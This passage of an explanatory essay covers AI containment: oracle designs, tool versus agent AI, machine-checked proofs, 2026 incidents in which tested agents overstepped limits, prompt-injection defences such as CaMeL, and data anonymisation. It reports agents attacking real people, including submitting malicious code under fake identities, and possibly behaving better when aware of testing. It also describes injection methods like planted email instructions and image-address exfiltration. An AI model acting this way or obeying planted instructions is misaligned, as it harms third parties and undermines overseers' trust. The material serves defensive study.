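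The design works only for questions whose answers an automatic system can score without anyone using them. Asking whether a medical treatment works, for example, is useful only if somebody tests the treatment after an erasure, without having seen the oracle's answer. The design also rules out questions about what will happen once the answer is known, such as how a market will react to the forecast. It works badly in emergencies, because after an erasure the users get no answer and must not ask a second oracle the same question. If they did, the first oracle would be predicting a world in which people had read the second one's answer.

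### The low-bandwidth oracle

The low-bandwidth oracle can only choose from a fixed list of answers that its operators believe are all safe, and people read the answer it chooses. A choice from 1,024 answers carries at most 10 bits (log₂ 1,024), while a hundred freely chosen letters can carry 470. A security engineer could give such an oracle a program's source code, ask which of the program's 1,024 functions contains a suspected flaw, and then inspect that function herself.

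The reward has to depend on the current answer alone. An oracle that also gained from later answers might give a series of answers that are each safe alone but dangerous together. Splitting a question between oracles can create the same problem. Suppose the engineer trusts messages of at most 5 bits, which allows 32 answers. She could ask one oracle which of 32 modules contains the flaw, and another which of that module's 32 functions contains it. This is safe if she can confirm the module before she asks about the function. But she may have no way to confirm it without finding the flaw. She would then have to read both answers before she could reward either oracle, and each oracle could supply half of a dangerous 10-bit message.

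Giving an answer must also not change which answer is best. The engineer's question is a good one because the flaw is in the same function whether or not the oracle names it. Asking which share will rise most this week is worse, because investors may buy whichever share the oracle names. Armstrong and O'Rourke think the worst questions are those where an unlikely outcome becomes likely just because the oracle picked it.

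The design can handle some questions with no obvious right answer. For example, a foundation choosing which research project to fund can fund both the oracle's choice and a random project from the list, then base the oracle's reward on how much better its choice turns out. The foundation has to pay for a second project, but its judgement of "better" can be entirely subjective.

| Request | Counterfactual oracle | Low-bandwidth oracle |
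|---|---|---|
| What will this share cost in three months? | Suitable, since the price is on public record | Suitable only if the answer barely affects the price |
| Will there be an outbreak if nobody is warned? | Suitable | Unsuitable if a "yes" leads people to prevent the outbreak, since the oracle would then be marked wrong |
| Which of these 20 projects should we fund? | Suitable only if somebody tries the projects without reading the answer | Suitable, with a random project for comparison |
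| Write a repair for this flaw | Suitable only if an automatic test can judge a repair that nobody has read | Unsuitable, because nobody can list the possible repairs in advance |

Both designs are much better at forecasting and choosing than at producing something new, such as a program, a proof or a plan. Most of the value of current AI systems comes from this kind of work, so these oracles would be a poor replacement for them. The designs also address only misaligned aims, not misuse.

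### Would anyone settle for answers?

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued for a looser restriction. He proposed "tool AI", which works out the best action and displays it for a person to consider, as Google Maps does with routes, whereas an agent would carry the action out. He thought that developers could usually separate the calculation from the execution, and that such a tool would have no reason to deceive anyone.

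Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that tools will lose out to agents, partly for economic reasons. If human review takes up half the time in a process, even an infinitely fast AI can only double the speed of the process. As AI improves, removing the person becomes more profitable, and the person may not be adding much anyway. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of computers, the human contribution shrank, and around 2007 human mistakes such as mouse slips increasingly decided games. People also check a tool's answers less as they come to trust it.

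Gwern also argues that acting makes a system more intelligent. A system learns faster if it can choose which data to study, which experiment to run next and how long to think about each problem. Gwern adds a short proof that an agent can always match a tool, because it can just answer questions whenever acting wouldn't help. This is again decision theory's argument for free options, which is reassuring only if the agent has the right goal.

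*Tools want to become agents* points out that when someone asks a tool for the best plan, the most capable resource they have for carrying it out may be the AI system itself. The best plan could then be to let the tool act as an agent.

Some critics reply that most of a model's intelligence comes from training on a huge, fixed body of data, and that acting adds little by comparison. On this view, agents are a specialised use of models that are basically tools. This answers part of the claim about intelligence but not the economic one. It also offers limited reassurance because, as Gwern observes, GPT-3 could already imitate agents well after learning only to predict text.

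A better reply is that Gwern's argument treats very different actions alike. Choosing training examples or deciding how long to compute doesn't require access to the outside world, so an operator can allow both inside a sandbox. An operator can also let a system act within limits instead of only giving advice. Trading firms, which Gwern uses as an example, let programs trade without human approval of each decision but tightly restrict which actions the programs may take. Confinement therefore reduces a system's intelligence less than Gwern suggests, although it will still hurt performance on tasks that need fresh information from the world.

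Events have supported Gwern's economic argument. Developers now sell agents for everything from programming to office work. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the companion website to the AI risk book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains that users want agents and that building them makes business sense. A system that only answers questions can still compete where a person, or preferably a machine, can check the answers quickly.

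### Answers that a machine can check

Some answers are much easier to check than to find. Lampson's customer could mask the bill because she could calculate it herself. She can't work out the proof of a hard theorem, but a computer program can check one. The author writes the proof in a formal language, and a proof checker such as Lean checks that every step follows from the rules. If the proof passes, it doesn't matter whether an honest mathematician or a misaligned AI system wrote it. Nobody has to read the proof, so people learn at most one bit from the author, which is whether the proof passed, and the author has almost no opportunity to influence them.

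Machine checking remains practical even for very long proofs. SiliconANGLE reported in September 2026 that an internal Anthropic model had formalised Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, proving 29,500 intermediate theorems. Mathematicians had expected the work to take several years. Human review at that scale would have cancelled most of the gain in speed, as Gwern's economic argument implies, but machine checking avoids the delay.

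The same method works for software. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* presented machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. Claude wrote the proofs, sometimes after fixing bugs it had found. Verification used to be so laborious that the proofs for one operating system kernel, seL4, took 20 person-years. A library's users can now rely on the proved properties without trusting Claude.

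But they can't rely on anything else about the code. One of the proofs, for a library for RISC-V chips, shows that single-threaded test programs built from the library can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. It doesn't cover larger inputs or programs that do several things at once, and it wouldn't rule out code that sent data to a stranger without causing a memory error. Somebody still has to decide which properties matter and state them correctly.

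Mistakes in that statement are a practical problem. The cryptography company Succinct used Claude to verify the mathematics behind one of its systems. *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, Succinct's report on the work, says that a mistake in the trusted base, the part the checker does not verify, had weakened one of the theorems. Claude proved the stronger version anyway. A misaligned system might have proved the weaker one, and the checker would have accepted it. Succinct found most of its problems only after building a tool to help people audit the work.

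Sometimes a computer can generate the statement too. Theorem, Anthropic's partner on the 123 libraries, had a model translate code from one proof language, Rocq, into another, Lean. Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* describes a program that uses the original code to derive the conditions a correct translation must meet, then checks the model's work against them. This is possible because the original code defines what the translation should do, but new software usually has no such original.

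Many answers can't be checked this way. A forecast can be checked only after the event, when the forecast is no longer useful. Nobody has a formal definition of a fair summary, a wise policy or a promising line of research, so a checker would have nothing to compare the answer with. Only a trial can establish the facts about the body that determine whether a drug works. Checking also does nothing to prevent misuse, since confirming that an exploit works would help an attacker.

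### When the sandbox is a test

Current proofs also cannot establish how a model will behave once it has access to the real world. Developers and governments therefore test models, often in sandboxes. In 2026, several of these tests affected people outside the tests.

The most serious case came from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. In July 2026 it gave seven models a security challenge to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately switched off the developers' safeguards against cyber misuse and allowed internet access, so this was not an escape from a sandbox. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of these to its own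 model, Claude Mythos 5, which had 43 runs. The other was one of 35 runs by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The remaining five models took no such actions in 44 runs.

In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge without exceeding its limits. But AISI says this doesn't fully explain the behaviour, because agents also exceeded their limits when they had the instructions they needed.

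AISI allowed internet access because the agents needed to download tools and because a human attacker would have the internet too. AISI judged the risk acceptable with earlier models and admits that it didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

Other tests were online when they were supposed to be offline. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. An outside partner had built the tests and told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but had connected it to the internet by mistake. Such incidents are rare, as a later scan of about 481 million transcripts found no further cases as serious. Still, an internet connection may be more dangerous when nobody knows about it, because a model that has been told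 its targets are simulated has less reason to hold back and its operators have less reason to watch it.

Both organisations then tightened their rules. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), from the end of August, Anthropic asks partners to run security tests offline by default, with a case-by-case review if a test needs the internet. It also asks them to confirm that each task is solvable and to tell the model what it must not do, a safeguard that still works if the network settings are wrong. AISI paused its riskiest tests and, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), resumed most of them around the start of October with live monitoring and tighter control of internet access.

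Anthropic soon went further and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9, reports that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In one type of case, it submitted a sensitive form that it should have left alone. Anthropic suspended access even though it describes the impact as minimal and the behaviour as much less severe than in the earlier incidents. Southern (2026) also reports the suspension in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

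### What an offline test misses

An offline test of hacking ability can underestimate what a model could do for an attacker with internet access. The size of the error depends on what the model would have looked up or downloaded. Testers can avoid much of this error by putting copies of the usual tools and manuals inside the sandbox. AISI is building finer controls that should allow some connections and block others. These controls can't make a connection perfectly one-way, because every request also sends information out. An agent that can ask for any one of 1,024 files can send 10 bits to whoever sees the request. This is Lampson's problem again, and his less demanding remedy of limiting the capacity is probably good enough for most tests.

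It is harder to learn offline how a model behaves when its actions have real consequences. AISI couldn't establish when Mythos 5 understood that it was dealing with real people. AISI (2026) later replayed the scenario and found that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person didn't lower the rate of attacks. Although this reflects badly on Mythos 5, it suggests that an offline replay can reproduce the dangerous behaviour.

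The results for newer Claude models are harder to interpret because the models attacked less often in the replays but said more often that they were being tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. An offline test can't easily settle this, since a model that behaves well because it has recognised the sandbox may act the same there as one that would behave well anywhere. Internet access makes a test more realistic, but a model may still recognise that a security challenge is artificial.

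Offline tests also reveal little about how the outside world responds. The July incident showed that a careful maintainer could stop an attack of this kind, and AISI noted that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow. A simulated maintainer could not have shown that. Testers could recruit volunteers, but people who have agreed to be deceived will be more suspicious than a maintainer on an ordinary working day. Testers cannot measure how unsuspecting strangers react to an attack without attacking them, so they should give up that measurement.

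For ordinary browsing, a copy of a website is a reasonable substitute for the live site. Researchers can see whether a model submits a form it should have left alone, without anyone receiving it. But copies go out of date and cover only the sites somebody thought to include. Customers' agents work on the live web with whatever permissions they have, so some mistakes that Anthropic used to find in its own tests may now first appear in customers' use.

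## Permissions for agents that read untrusted text

An agent that works on the live web reads text written by strangers. So does an assistant that handles email, because anyone who knows the address can send a message. Both are therefore exposed to prompt injection, in which an agent follows instructions planted in the text it reads as if they came from its user. The programmer Simon Willison coined the term in 2022. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) imagines an email telling an assistant that its owner wants all password-reset messages forwarded to another address and then deleted.

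The attack works because a language model receives the user's request and the stranger's email as one sequence of text and can't reliably tell who wrote which part. Willison named it after SQL injection, where text that somebody types into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by keeping commands and data apart, but language models have no such separation, and they are useful because they follow instructions in ordinary language.

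Some companies sell filters that they say catch 95% of prompt injection attacks, which Simon Willison considers a failing grade in web security. If each malicious email has a 5% chance of getting through, an attacker who sends 20 independent versions has a 64% chance of getting at least one through. Many developers therefore assume that some attacks will succeed, and they restrict what the agent can do.

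### Three conditions and the Rule of Two

Willison identifies three conditions that together let an attacker steal data: the agent can see private data, it reads untrusted content, and it has some way to send data out. Even an agent without email can send data out if it can load images from the web, because it can put stolen data in an image's address. When researchers demonstrated such attacks on products from Microsoft, GitHub and others, the makers usually responded by blocking the route the data took. But people who combine tools from different makers can easily recreate all three conditions without noticing.

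Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this into a design rule. Until developers can reliably detect prompt injection, an agent working without supervision should have at most two of three properties in a session: processing untrusted input, having access to private data or sensitive systems, and being able to communicate externally or change things. The last property is broader than Willison's because an attacker can do harm without stealing data, for example by making an agent delete files or pay a false invoice.

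For an assistant that reads email, sees private files and sends messages, each way of following the rule removes some ordinary task.

| What the developer removes | What the assistant may still do | An ordinary task that is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted text | Read and answer email from approved senders | Answering a new customer |
| Private data | Read and answer any email without seeing the user's files, calendar or old messages | Checking whether the user is free on Tuesday before accepting an invitation |
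| Freedom to send | Read everything and write drafts, which go out only to trusted recipients or after the user approves them | Sending a stranger a document while the user is asleep |

Most people would probably do best to let the agent draft messages but not send them, because a good draft saves most of the work. Meta also allows an agent's permissions to change partway through a session. An agent could research a topic on the web without access to private data, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal files, but it still couldn't send anyone the result by itself.

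These restrictions apply to every email, although very few are attacks. A less restrictive safeguard would let the assistant keep all three abilities while preventing the stranger's text from controlling how it uses them.

### Two models and a program

In 2023 Willison proposed splitting the agent into two language models. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the idea with a request to find some meeting notes and send a summary to a colleague. A "privileged" model reads the request and decides on the steps, but never sees the notes. A "quarantined" model reads the notes and writes the summary, but has no tools. Instructions hidden in the notes can spoil the summary, but they can't make the agent send another email.

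An attacker who edits the notes can still do damage if the notes supply a detail that the next step uses. Suppose the user wants the summary sent to whoever the notes list as chair. The privileged model correctly plans to send one email, but the attacker can choose who receives it by changing the name of the chair.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and co-authors at Google DeepMind presented in 2025, deals with this by tracking where each piece of data came from. Willison (2025) welcomed it in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, having seen "alarmingly little progress" over the previous two and a half years. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, use a short program to show how it works. The user wants to tell Bob about a meeting at 3pm, and Bob's email address is somewhere in a chat channel's messages.

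1. The privileged model turns the request into a program in a restricted form of Python. The program reads the channel, has the quarantined model extract Bob's address, and sends the message to that address.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software and not a language model, runs the program. It reads the channel and tags the messages with their origin and with who may read them.
3. The quarantined model returns an address. The interpreter tags the address as untrusted too, because it came from untrusted messages.
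4. Before sending, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that looks at the action, the data it uses and the tags on that data, and then allows or refuses the action.

If an attacker has posted a false address for Bob, a policy against untrusted recipients will stop the message. It will also stop the message if the address is genuine, because the tags record where data came from, not whether it is true. TechSpot describes a less drastic option, in which CaMeL asks the user to confirm the action.

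### What the protection costs

Researchers usually test these defences on AgentDojo, a set of 97 simulated tasks in office work, banking, travel and Slack, a workplace chat service. They run each task normally and again with malicious instructions planted in the data. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but that it completed only 29 of the 97 tasks (30%) when there was no attack. The paper's own defence, also called SecureClaw, lets the agent choose each step after seeing the result of the last, and it completed 59. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that five models without CaMeL completed 71% of the AgentDojo tasks on average. The models and set-ups differ, so the gap between 71% and 30% is only a rough estimate of how much CaMeL reduces task completion.

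Part of the drop in task success comes from the policies. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, ran CaMeL three times on each of AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks. With GPT-5.2, it succeeded in 32 of 48 runs with the policies off and 18 with them on. Somebody also has to write the policies separately for each task, as *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) points out.

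The rest of the loss comes from planning without seeing the data. To measure this, Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL without policies on AssetOpsBench, a set of tasks in managing industrial equipment. Task completion fell by 21.6 percentage points on average. Most failures happened because the need for another step became clear only after the program was running. The two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, lost only 13.4 points, presumably because their plans covered more of what could happen. Better models should reduce this part of the loss, but they won't help where a policy forbids the action the task requires.

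CaMeL also needs more computing than an undefended agent. For the median AgentDojo task, it needs 2.82 times as much input text and 2.73 times as much output text, according to *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025).

AgentDojo may make CaMeL look better than it would be in practice. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) found in *AgentDyn* that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan along the way. They wrote 60 tasks that all require this, and each also includes a helpful instruction from a third party, such as a checkout page that asks the customer to log in first. Three commercial models completed between 52% and 60% of these tasks without a defence, and none with CaMeL. The test almost guarantees that result, because CaMeL fixes its program before it reads anything. Most people's work probably requires changes of plan more often than AgentDojo's tasks do, but less often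 than AgentDyn's.

A model's good score against fixed attacks is a poor reason to give it all three permissions, because real attackers can adapt. On a version of AgentDojo for teams of agents, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that fixed attacks on undefended models succeeded 12.9% of the time on average, but only 1.5% of the time against Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) let an attacking model revise its emails after each failure. The attacking model got an assistant based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 to send an unauthorised email in 96.7% of scenarios, compared with 0.67% for unrevised emails.

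### Successors to CaMeL

Several systems from 2026 try to recover some of the lost tasks. One of them, Randori, is an agent built by Garby and colleagues that first practises in an artificial copy of its environment, where it can correct mistakes in its program without touching real data. The planning model can also "endorse" a piece of untrusted data, which means declaring in advance that the program may use it for a sensitive action. An attacker can't influence this choice, because the model makes it before the agent reads any outside text. With GPT-5.2, Randori succeeded in 36 of 48 banking runs, twice as many as CaMeL with its policies on. Across three models, attacks succeeded in 2 of 1,296 attacked runs.

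Garby and colleagues also found gaps in CaMeL's tracking. Suppose a program sets a variable to "rich" and changes it to "poor" only if the account balance is low. If the balance is high, the change never runs, so CaMeL doesn't tag the variable as secret, even though its value reveals that the balance isn't low. Randori's interpreter has a machine-checked proof that it prevents leaks of this kind.

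Nikolaou and colleagues' system, CaMeLoT, checks the whole program before running any of it. For example, a company may require its incident response team to approve disconnecting any computer from the network. If CaMeL's program lacks the approval step, the agent may do a long analysis and then fail. CaMeLoT finds the missing step before the analysis begins and asks the planning model to repair the program, so the task can still succeed.

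Teams of agents create a new vulnerability. Peters-Gill and colleagues had a coordinating agent obtain job applicants' details from a database agent and pass a summary to a third agent, which was supposed to send it to a colleague on Slack. They hid an instruction in the database, and it reached the third agent in the summary. Although all three agents were running CaMeL, the third treated the whole message as a request from its user and emailed the details to an outside address. The remedy is to send instructions and data between agents separately, so that the receiving agent's planner sees only the instructions. This reduced the success rate of attacks from 0.2% to zero on their version of AgentDojo, and lowered task completion by a further 3.2 points on AssetOpsBench.

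Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder to protect because they normally look at the screen before every click. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) have the planner write out in advance what to do in each situation that might come up, such as a cookie notice covering the page. The plans contain about 40 branches on average, compared with 4 for AgentDojo. Of 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could do without the defence, the protected version completed 28% on the first attempt and 57% in at least one of five attempts. The 57% figure matters only if somebody can tell which attempt worked and the failed attempts do no damage.

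An attacker can still influence which branch the agent takes, for instance with an advertisement that looks like a cookie notice. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) presents COBRA, which checks the agent's web requests against an approved map of what each site lets users do. It is still an open question how a planner that can't see the screen should recover when something unexpected happens.

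### When the text decides the next step

Better planning can't help when the user wants the agent to follow instructions in a text. Both successful attacks on Randori involved the same task, reading a file and making the payment it describes. The attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. If Randori isn't allowed to endorse the file's contents, it blocks the attack but can't do the task. CaMeL's designers had encountered the same case and excluded it from the threats they meant to stop. Garby and colleagues regard it as a limit of any defence that tracks only where data comes from.

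Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL with its policies off on a banking task that required it to follow the instructions in a file exactly. The planning model couldn't see the file, so it wrote a program that could use any tool, depending on what the file said. This was a clever way to do the task, but the same flexibility gave control of every tool to anyone who could change the file.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian generalize the argument. Suppose an agent receives an email requesting a travel refund that the department head has supposedly approved. The approval may be real or an attacker may have invented it, but the agent has exactly the same information in both cases. It can refuse more of the forged requests only by refusing more of the genuine ones, as with honest users and attackers who send identical text.

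The stakes determine which error is worse. Suppose 99 of every 100 payment requests are genuine, and an agent gains 1 unit by paying a genuine request but loses 200 by paying a forged one. Paying all 100 would lose a net 101 units, so the agent does better to refuse them all, including the 99 genuine ones.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian accept that their proof doesn't show how often real cases are indistinguishable. That depends on what the agent can verify. If the company records approvals in its expense system, the agent can look there, and a forged sentence in an email no longer matters. A cryptographic signature can confirm who sent a message. But each check covers only some claims, and an attacker can switch to a claim that nobody can check. The loss is unavoidable only for requests that depend on unverifiable claims. Such requests are probably much rarer in a company with good records than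 in a private inbox.

The user can also let the text determine which action the agent takes from a short list. For example, an assistant could accept an invitation, decline it or suggest another time, depending on what the email says. A stranger's email then has at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, of influence over what the assistant does. This works if every option is acceptable even when an attacker picks it. It doesn't work for "pay the amount on the invoice to the account on the invoice", because an attacker who writes the invoice can choose both the amount and the account.

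### Asking the user

A person can approve the actions an agent shouldn't take alone. Meta requires this, or some equally reliable check, when an agent needs all three properties at once. The user may know things the agent can't find out, such as whether she ordered the goods on an invoice, and she can phone the supplier.

Her attention is limited, however. If an assistant takes 60 actions a day and she spends 20 seconds on each, approval takes 20 minutes a day. If one action in 1,000 is malicious, she will see one about every 17 days. Meta warns that users may confirm such requests blindly, and says that approval is poorly suited to background work. In tests by Li and colleagues, agents asked for confirmation so often that the researchers had to instruct them to finish without asking.

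An assistant that tracks where data came from can ask for approval less often and give the user more information when it does. If a stranger's text influenced only 5 of the 60 actions, the assistant could ask about just those, which would take the user less than two minutes a day. It could also tell her that the account number on an invoice came from today's email and differs from the one the supplier used last month. If it only asked whether to pay the invoice, she would have little reason to check the number.

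Approving a whole plan at the start takes even less attention, and CaMeL allows this because it writes the program before the agent acts. But if the task is to pay whatever a file requests, the plan doesn't yet contain the amount or the recipient, so the user has to approve that payment after the agent has read the file.

Users can also say in advance which actions need their approval. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested assistants on emails in which a colleague requested both an authorised internal task and an unauthorised message to an outsider. GPT-5.4 sent the outside message in 34% of cases, but never did so when the user had said that external messages needed her approval. The same instruction reduced GPT-5.2's rate from 65% to 12%. Such an instruction is easy to add, but it depends on the model obeying it, whereas CaMeL's interpreter enforces its policies whatever the model does.

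Programmers already approve fewer of their coding agents' steps individually. Willison reports that in 2026 Anthropic changed the default on several plans to "auto mode", in which its coding agent asks for permission less often. Programmers can usually undo a bad change to their code, but an email that has reached a stranger can't be recalled, so asking before sending an email will stay worth the interruption for longer than asking before a code edit.

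## Redacting personal and secret data

A company can prevent an AI agent from leaking private information by redacting it before the agent sees it, rather than limiting what the agent may do with it. Deleting names is the obvious first step, but it often fails to hide whom the data describes, as statisticians and computer scientists learned long before language models existed.

### Why deleting names fails

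*Lowering the cost of anonymization*, a PhD thesis, describes a database of state employees' hospital visits that a Massachusetts health insurance organisation released to researchers in 1997. The organisation had removed names, phone numbers, full addresses and social security numbers, but kept each patient's ZIP code, date of birth and gender because the researchers needed them for statistics. The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney matched these details against a public voter register and found the governor's medical records.

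Like the governor, most people in the US may be identifiable from their ZIP code, date of birth and gender. An estimate cited in *On Syntactic Anonymity and Differential Privacy* puts the share at 87%. It is so high because each ZIP code has many possible combinations of birth date and gender, roughly 58,400 if we count 365 birthdays, 80 birth years and two genders. If 10,000 people live in a ZIP code and their combinations are random, about 84% of them share theirs with nobody else there.

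Facts that identify people in combination are called quasi-identifiers. Deleting them as well would prevent the matching, but a researcher who wants to know whether a disease mainly affects older people needs the patients' ages. Publishers usually compromise by making quasi-identifiers less precise. Under a rule called k-anonymity, every combination of them must appear in at least k records. A publisher might replace dates of birth with decades and shorten ZIP codes until each combination covers ten people. Someone looking for a neighbour's record then finds ten candidates. But if all ten have cancer, the searcher still learns that the neighbour has it. A stricter rule, ℓ-diversity, therefore also requires the sensitive fact to vary within each group.

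In *The Cost of Privacy*, Brickell and Shmatikov (2008) tested whether blurring is worthwhile. They used the 45,222 records of the Adult database, a standard data set that includes people's age, education, occupation, marital status and salary. As a baseline, they left out either all the quasi-identifiers or the sensitive fact, so that nobody could connect the two. They measured how much a blurred version improved an attacker's guesses about the sensitive fact and a researcher's predictions, compared with this baseline.

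In one test, the sensitive fact was a person's occupation, and the attacker knew the person's age, sex and race.

| What the publisher releases | Attacker's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Occupations without age, sex or race | 13.3% |
| The complete data | 23.7% |
| Data blurred to k = 10 | 22.9% |
| Data blurred to k = 1,000 | 22.2% |
| Data blurred to ℓ = 10 | 17.3% |
| Data blurred to ℓ = 15 | 13.3% |

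Even groups of at least 1,000 people barely hindered the attacker. The strictest rule stopped the attack, but the result was no better than leaving out age, sex and race. The researcher's best predictions of marital status were right 69.5% of the time with the complete data and 69.3% with occupations left out. Predictions from all the blurred versions were less accurate.

Brickell and Shmatikov conclude that "even modest privacy gains require almost complete destruction of the data-mining utility", which is too strong as a general claim. The researcher in their test had only 0.2 percentage points to gain, so the blurred data had almost no chance to prove useful. Equal percentage-point gains can also differ in importance, since a slightly better prediction may save lives while a slightly better guess about someone's job may do no harm. The experiment is more convincing as evidence that a large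 k doesn't guarantee privacy.

Blurring can work perfectly in principle. Brickell and Shmatikov construct a table from coin flips in which deleting one column completely protects the sensitive fact without making the table less useful to the researcher. This is similar to the earlier example that used XOR to hide one coin behind another. They doubt that real data often has this structure. They also point out that a publisher who knew in advance which analyses people wanted could run them on the original data and release only the results.

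### What a useful database has to reveal

Even statistical results can reveal private information about people. In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that access to a statistical database should not let anyone learn anything about an individual that they couldn't learn without it. Dwork and Naor (2010), in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases*, prove that no useful database can achieve this in general. In their example, a person's exact height is private, and a database gives women's average height by nationality. Someone who has heard that Terry Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman can use the database to work out her height, even if she isn't in it. Neither piece of information reveals much alone.

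The proof generalises the example:

1. The database gives useful answers that people couldn't have guessed beforehand.
2. Somebody who knows those answers turns them into a string of random-looking bits, r.
3. They combine r with a secret about one person by XOR and publish the result. To anyone without r, it looks like noise.
4. Anyone who can query the database gets the answers, computes r and recovers the secret.

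A version of the proof covers databases that add noise to their answers, as long as the answers stay close to the truth. Dwork and Naor admit that such a helper is contrived, but they argue that a database can't prevent every disclosure and still be useful. In their words, "the obstacle is usefulness itself". Encryption avoids the problem because the intended reader has a key and the eavesdropper doesn't, whereas a public database gives the honest analyst and the snooper the same answers.

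The problem also arises in ordinary medical research. A study that links smoking to cancer teaches an insurer something about every smoker, including those who were not in the study. The only way to meet Dalenius's goal is to hide the link, which the study was meant to find.

Cynthia Dwork and Frank McSherry proposed a more modest goal, differential privacy, which promises people that taking part will make little difference to what happens to them. Let K be a randomised procedure that turns data into a published result, and let D₁ and D₂ be two data sets that are identical except that one contains one extra person. K gives ε-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

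Pr[K(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[K(D₂) ∈ S].

A smaller ε gives more privacy. At ε = 0.1, e^ε is about 1.105, so if a smoker has a 10% chance of losing her insurance because of a study even if she doesn't take part, taking part could raise that chance to at most about 11%. She may still lose her insurance because of what the study found about smokers, but her own record will have contributed very little.

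Suppose a hospital wants to publish how many of its patients have a certain disease. Adding or removing one patient changes the count by at most 1. The hospital can achieve ε-differential privacy by adding a random number x from the Laplace distribution, whose density is

(ε/2) e^(−ε|x|).

Shifting this curve sideways by 1 changes its height at any point by a factor of at most e^ε, as the definition requires. At ε = 0.1, the noise has a scale of 1/ε = 10 and a standard deviation of about 14.

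If 20 patients have the disease, noise of this size makes the count unreliable, and the published number will be negative about 7% of the time. If 10,000 patients have it, the typical error is 0.14%, which hardly anyone would notice. A snooper who knows the status of every patient but one, and thinks the last patient has a 50% chance of having the disease, will guess that patient's status correctly about 52% of the time, compared with 50% without the published count.

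The guarantee weakens with every question, because someone who asks repeatedly can average out the noise. A hundred counts at ε = 0.1 together satisfy only ε = 10, so one person's presence could make some result 22,000 times as likely. To keep the total at ε = 0.1, the hospital has to add a hundred times as much noise to each count, and the typical error on a count of 10,000 rises to 14%.

Differential privacy preserves facts about populations, such as how common a disease is or whether a drug works on average, but it is designed to hide facts about any one person. It also obscures much about small groups, including people with rare diseases, who may have the most to gain from research. A doctor who asks an AI system which drug suits a particular patient needs an answer that depends heavily on that patient. Most requests to assistants similarly concern one person, one contract or one machine.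 Noise strong enough to hide that subject would ruin the answer, so these requests need a different kind of protection.

### Sharing one fact without the others

In *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (2020), Trask, Bluemke and colleagues start from the question of who should be able to know what, when, and what they may do with it. A system has "structured transparency" to the extent that it enforces the answers. A bomb-sniffing dog is an old example, since it can show that a bag is safe without revealing anything else about its contents.

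Much of what looks like a conflict between privacy and usefulness comes from what has been called the bundling problem, where people can't share one fact without sharing others. A driver's licence proves that its holder is old enough to enter a bar, but also shows everything else printed on it. Redacting the other details doesn't help, because they make the date of birth believable, and no doorman would accept the date on its own. Similarly, a video that shows whether a suspect was in a certain place also shows everyone else who was there.

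The remedies are limited because whoever receives a fact can copy it and use it for something else, and Trask and colleagues think no technology can fully prevent this. A trusted third party could look at the licence and report only that the holder is old enough, but it would then know everything on the licence, and somebody would have to oversee the third party. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (2023) also notes that the holder of a record may edit it before passing it on, without the recipient noticing.

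Cryptography can sometimes replace the third party. Suppose three hospitals have 12, 7 and 5 patients with a rare disease and want to know the total without revealing their own figures. Each splits its figure into three random parts that add up to it. The first might split 12 into 40, −65 and 37. It keeps one part and sends one to each of the others. Each hospital then adds up the three parts it holds and announces the sum. The announced sums add up to 24, although no hospital has seen another's figure. (Real systems use arithmetic that wraps around like a clock, so that single parts reveal nothing at all.)

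This is a simple case of secure multi-party computation, which can in theory handle any calculation. Homomorphic encryption lets a single company calculate on encrypted data that it can't read. Trask and colleagues warn that homomorphic encryption needs heavy computation even for fairly simple tasks, while multi-party computation needs less but requires many more messages. Both requirements matter for language models, which perform billions of calculations for each word.

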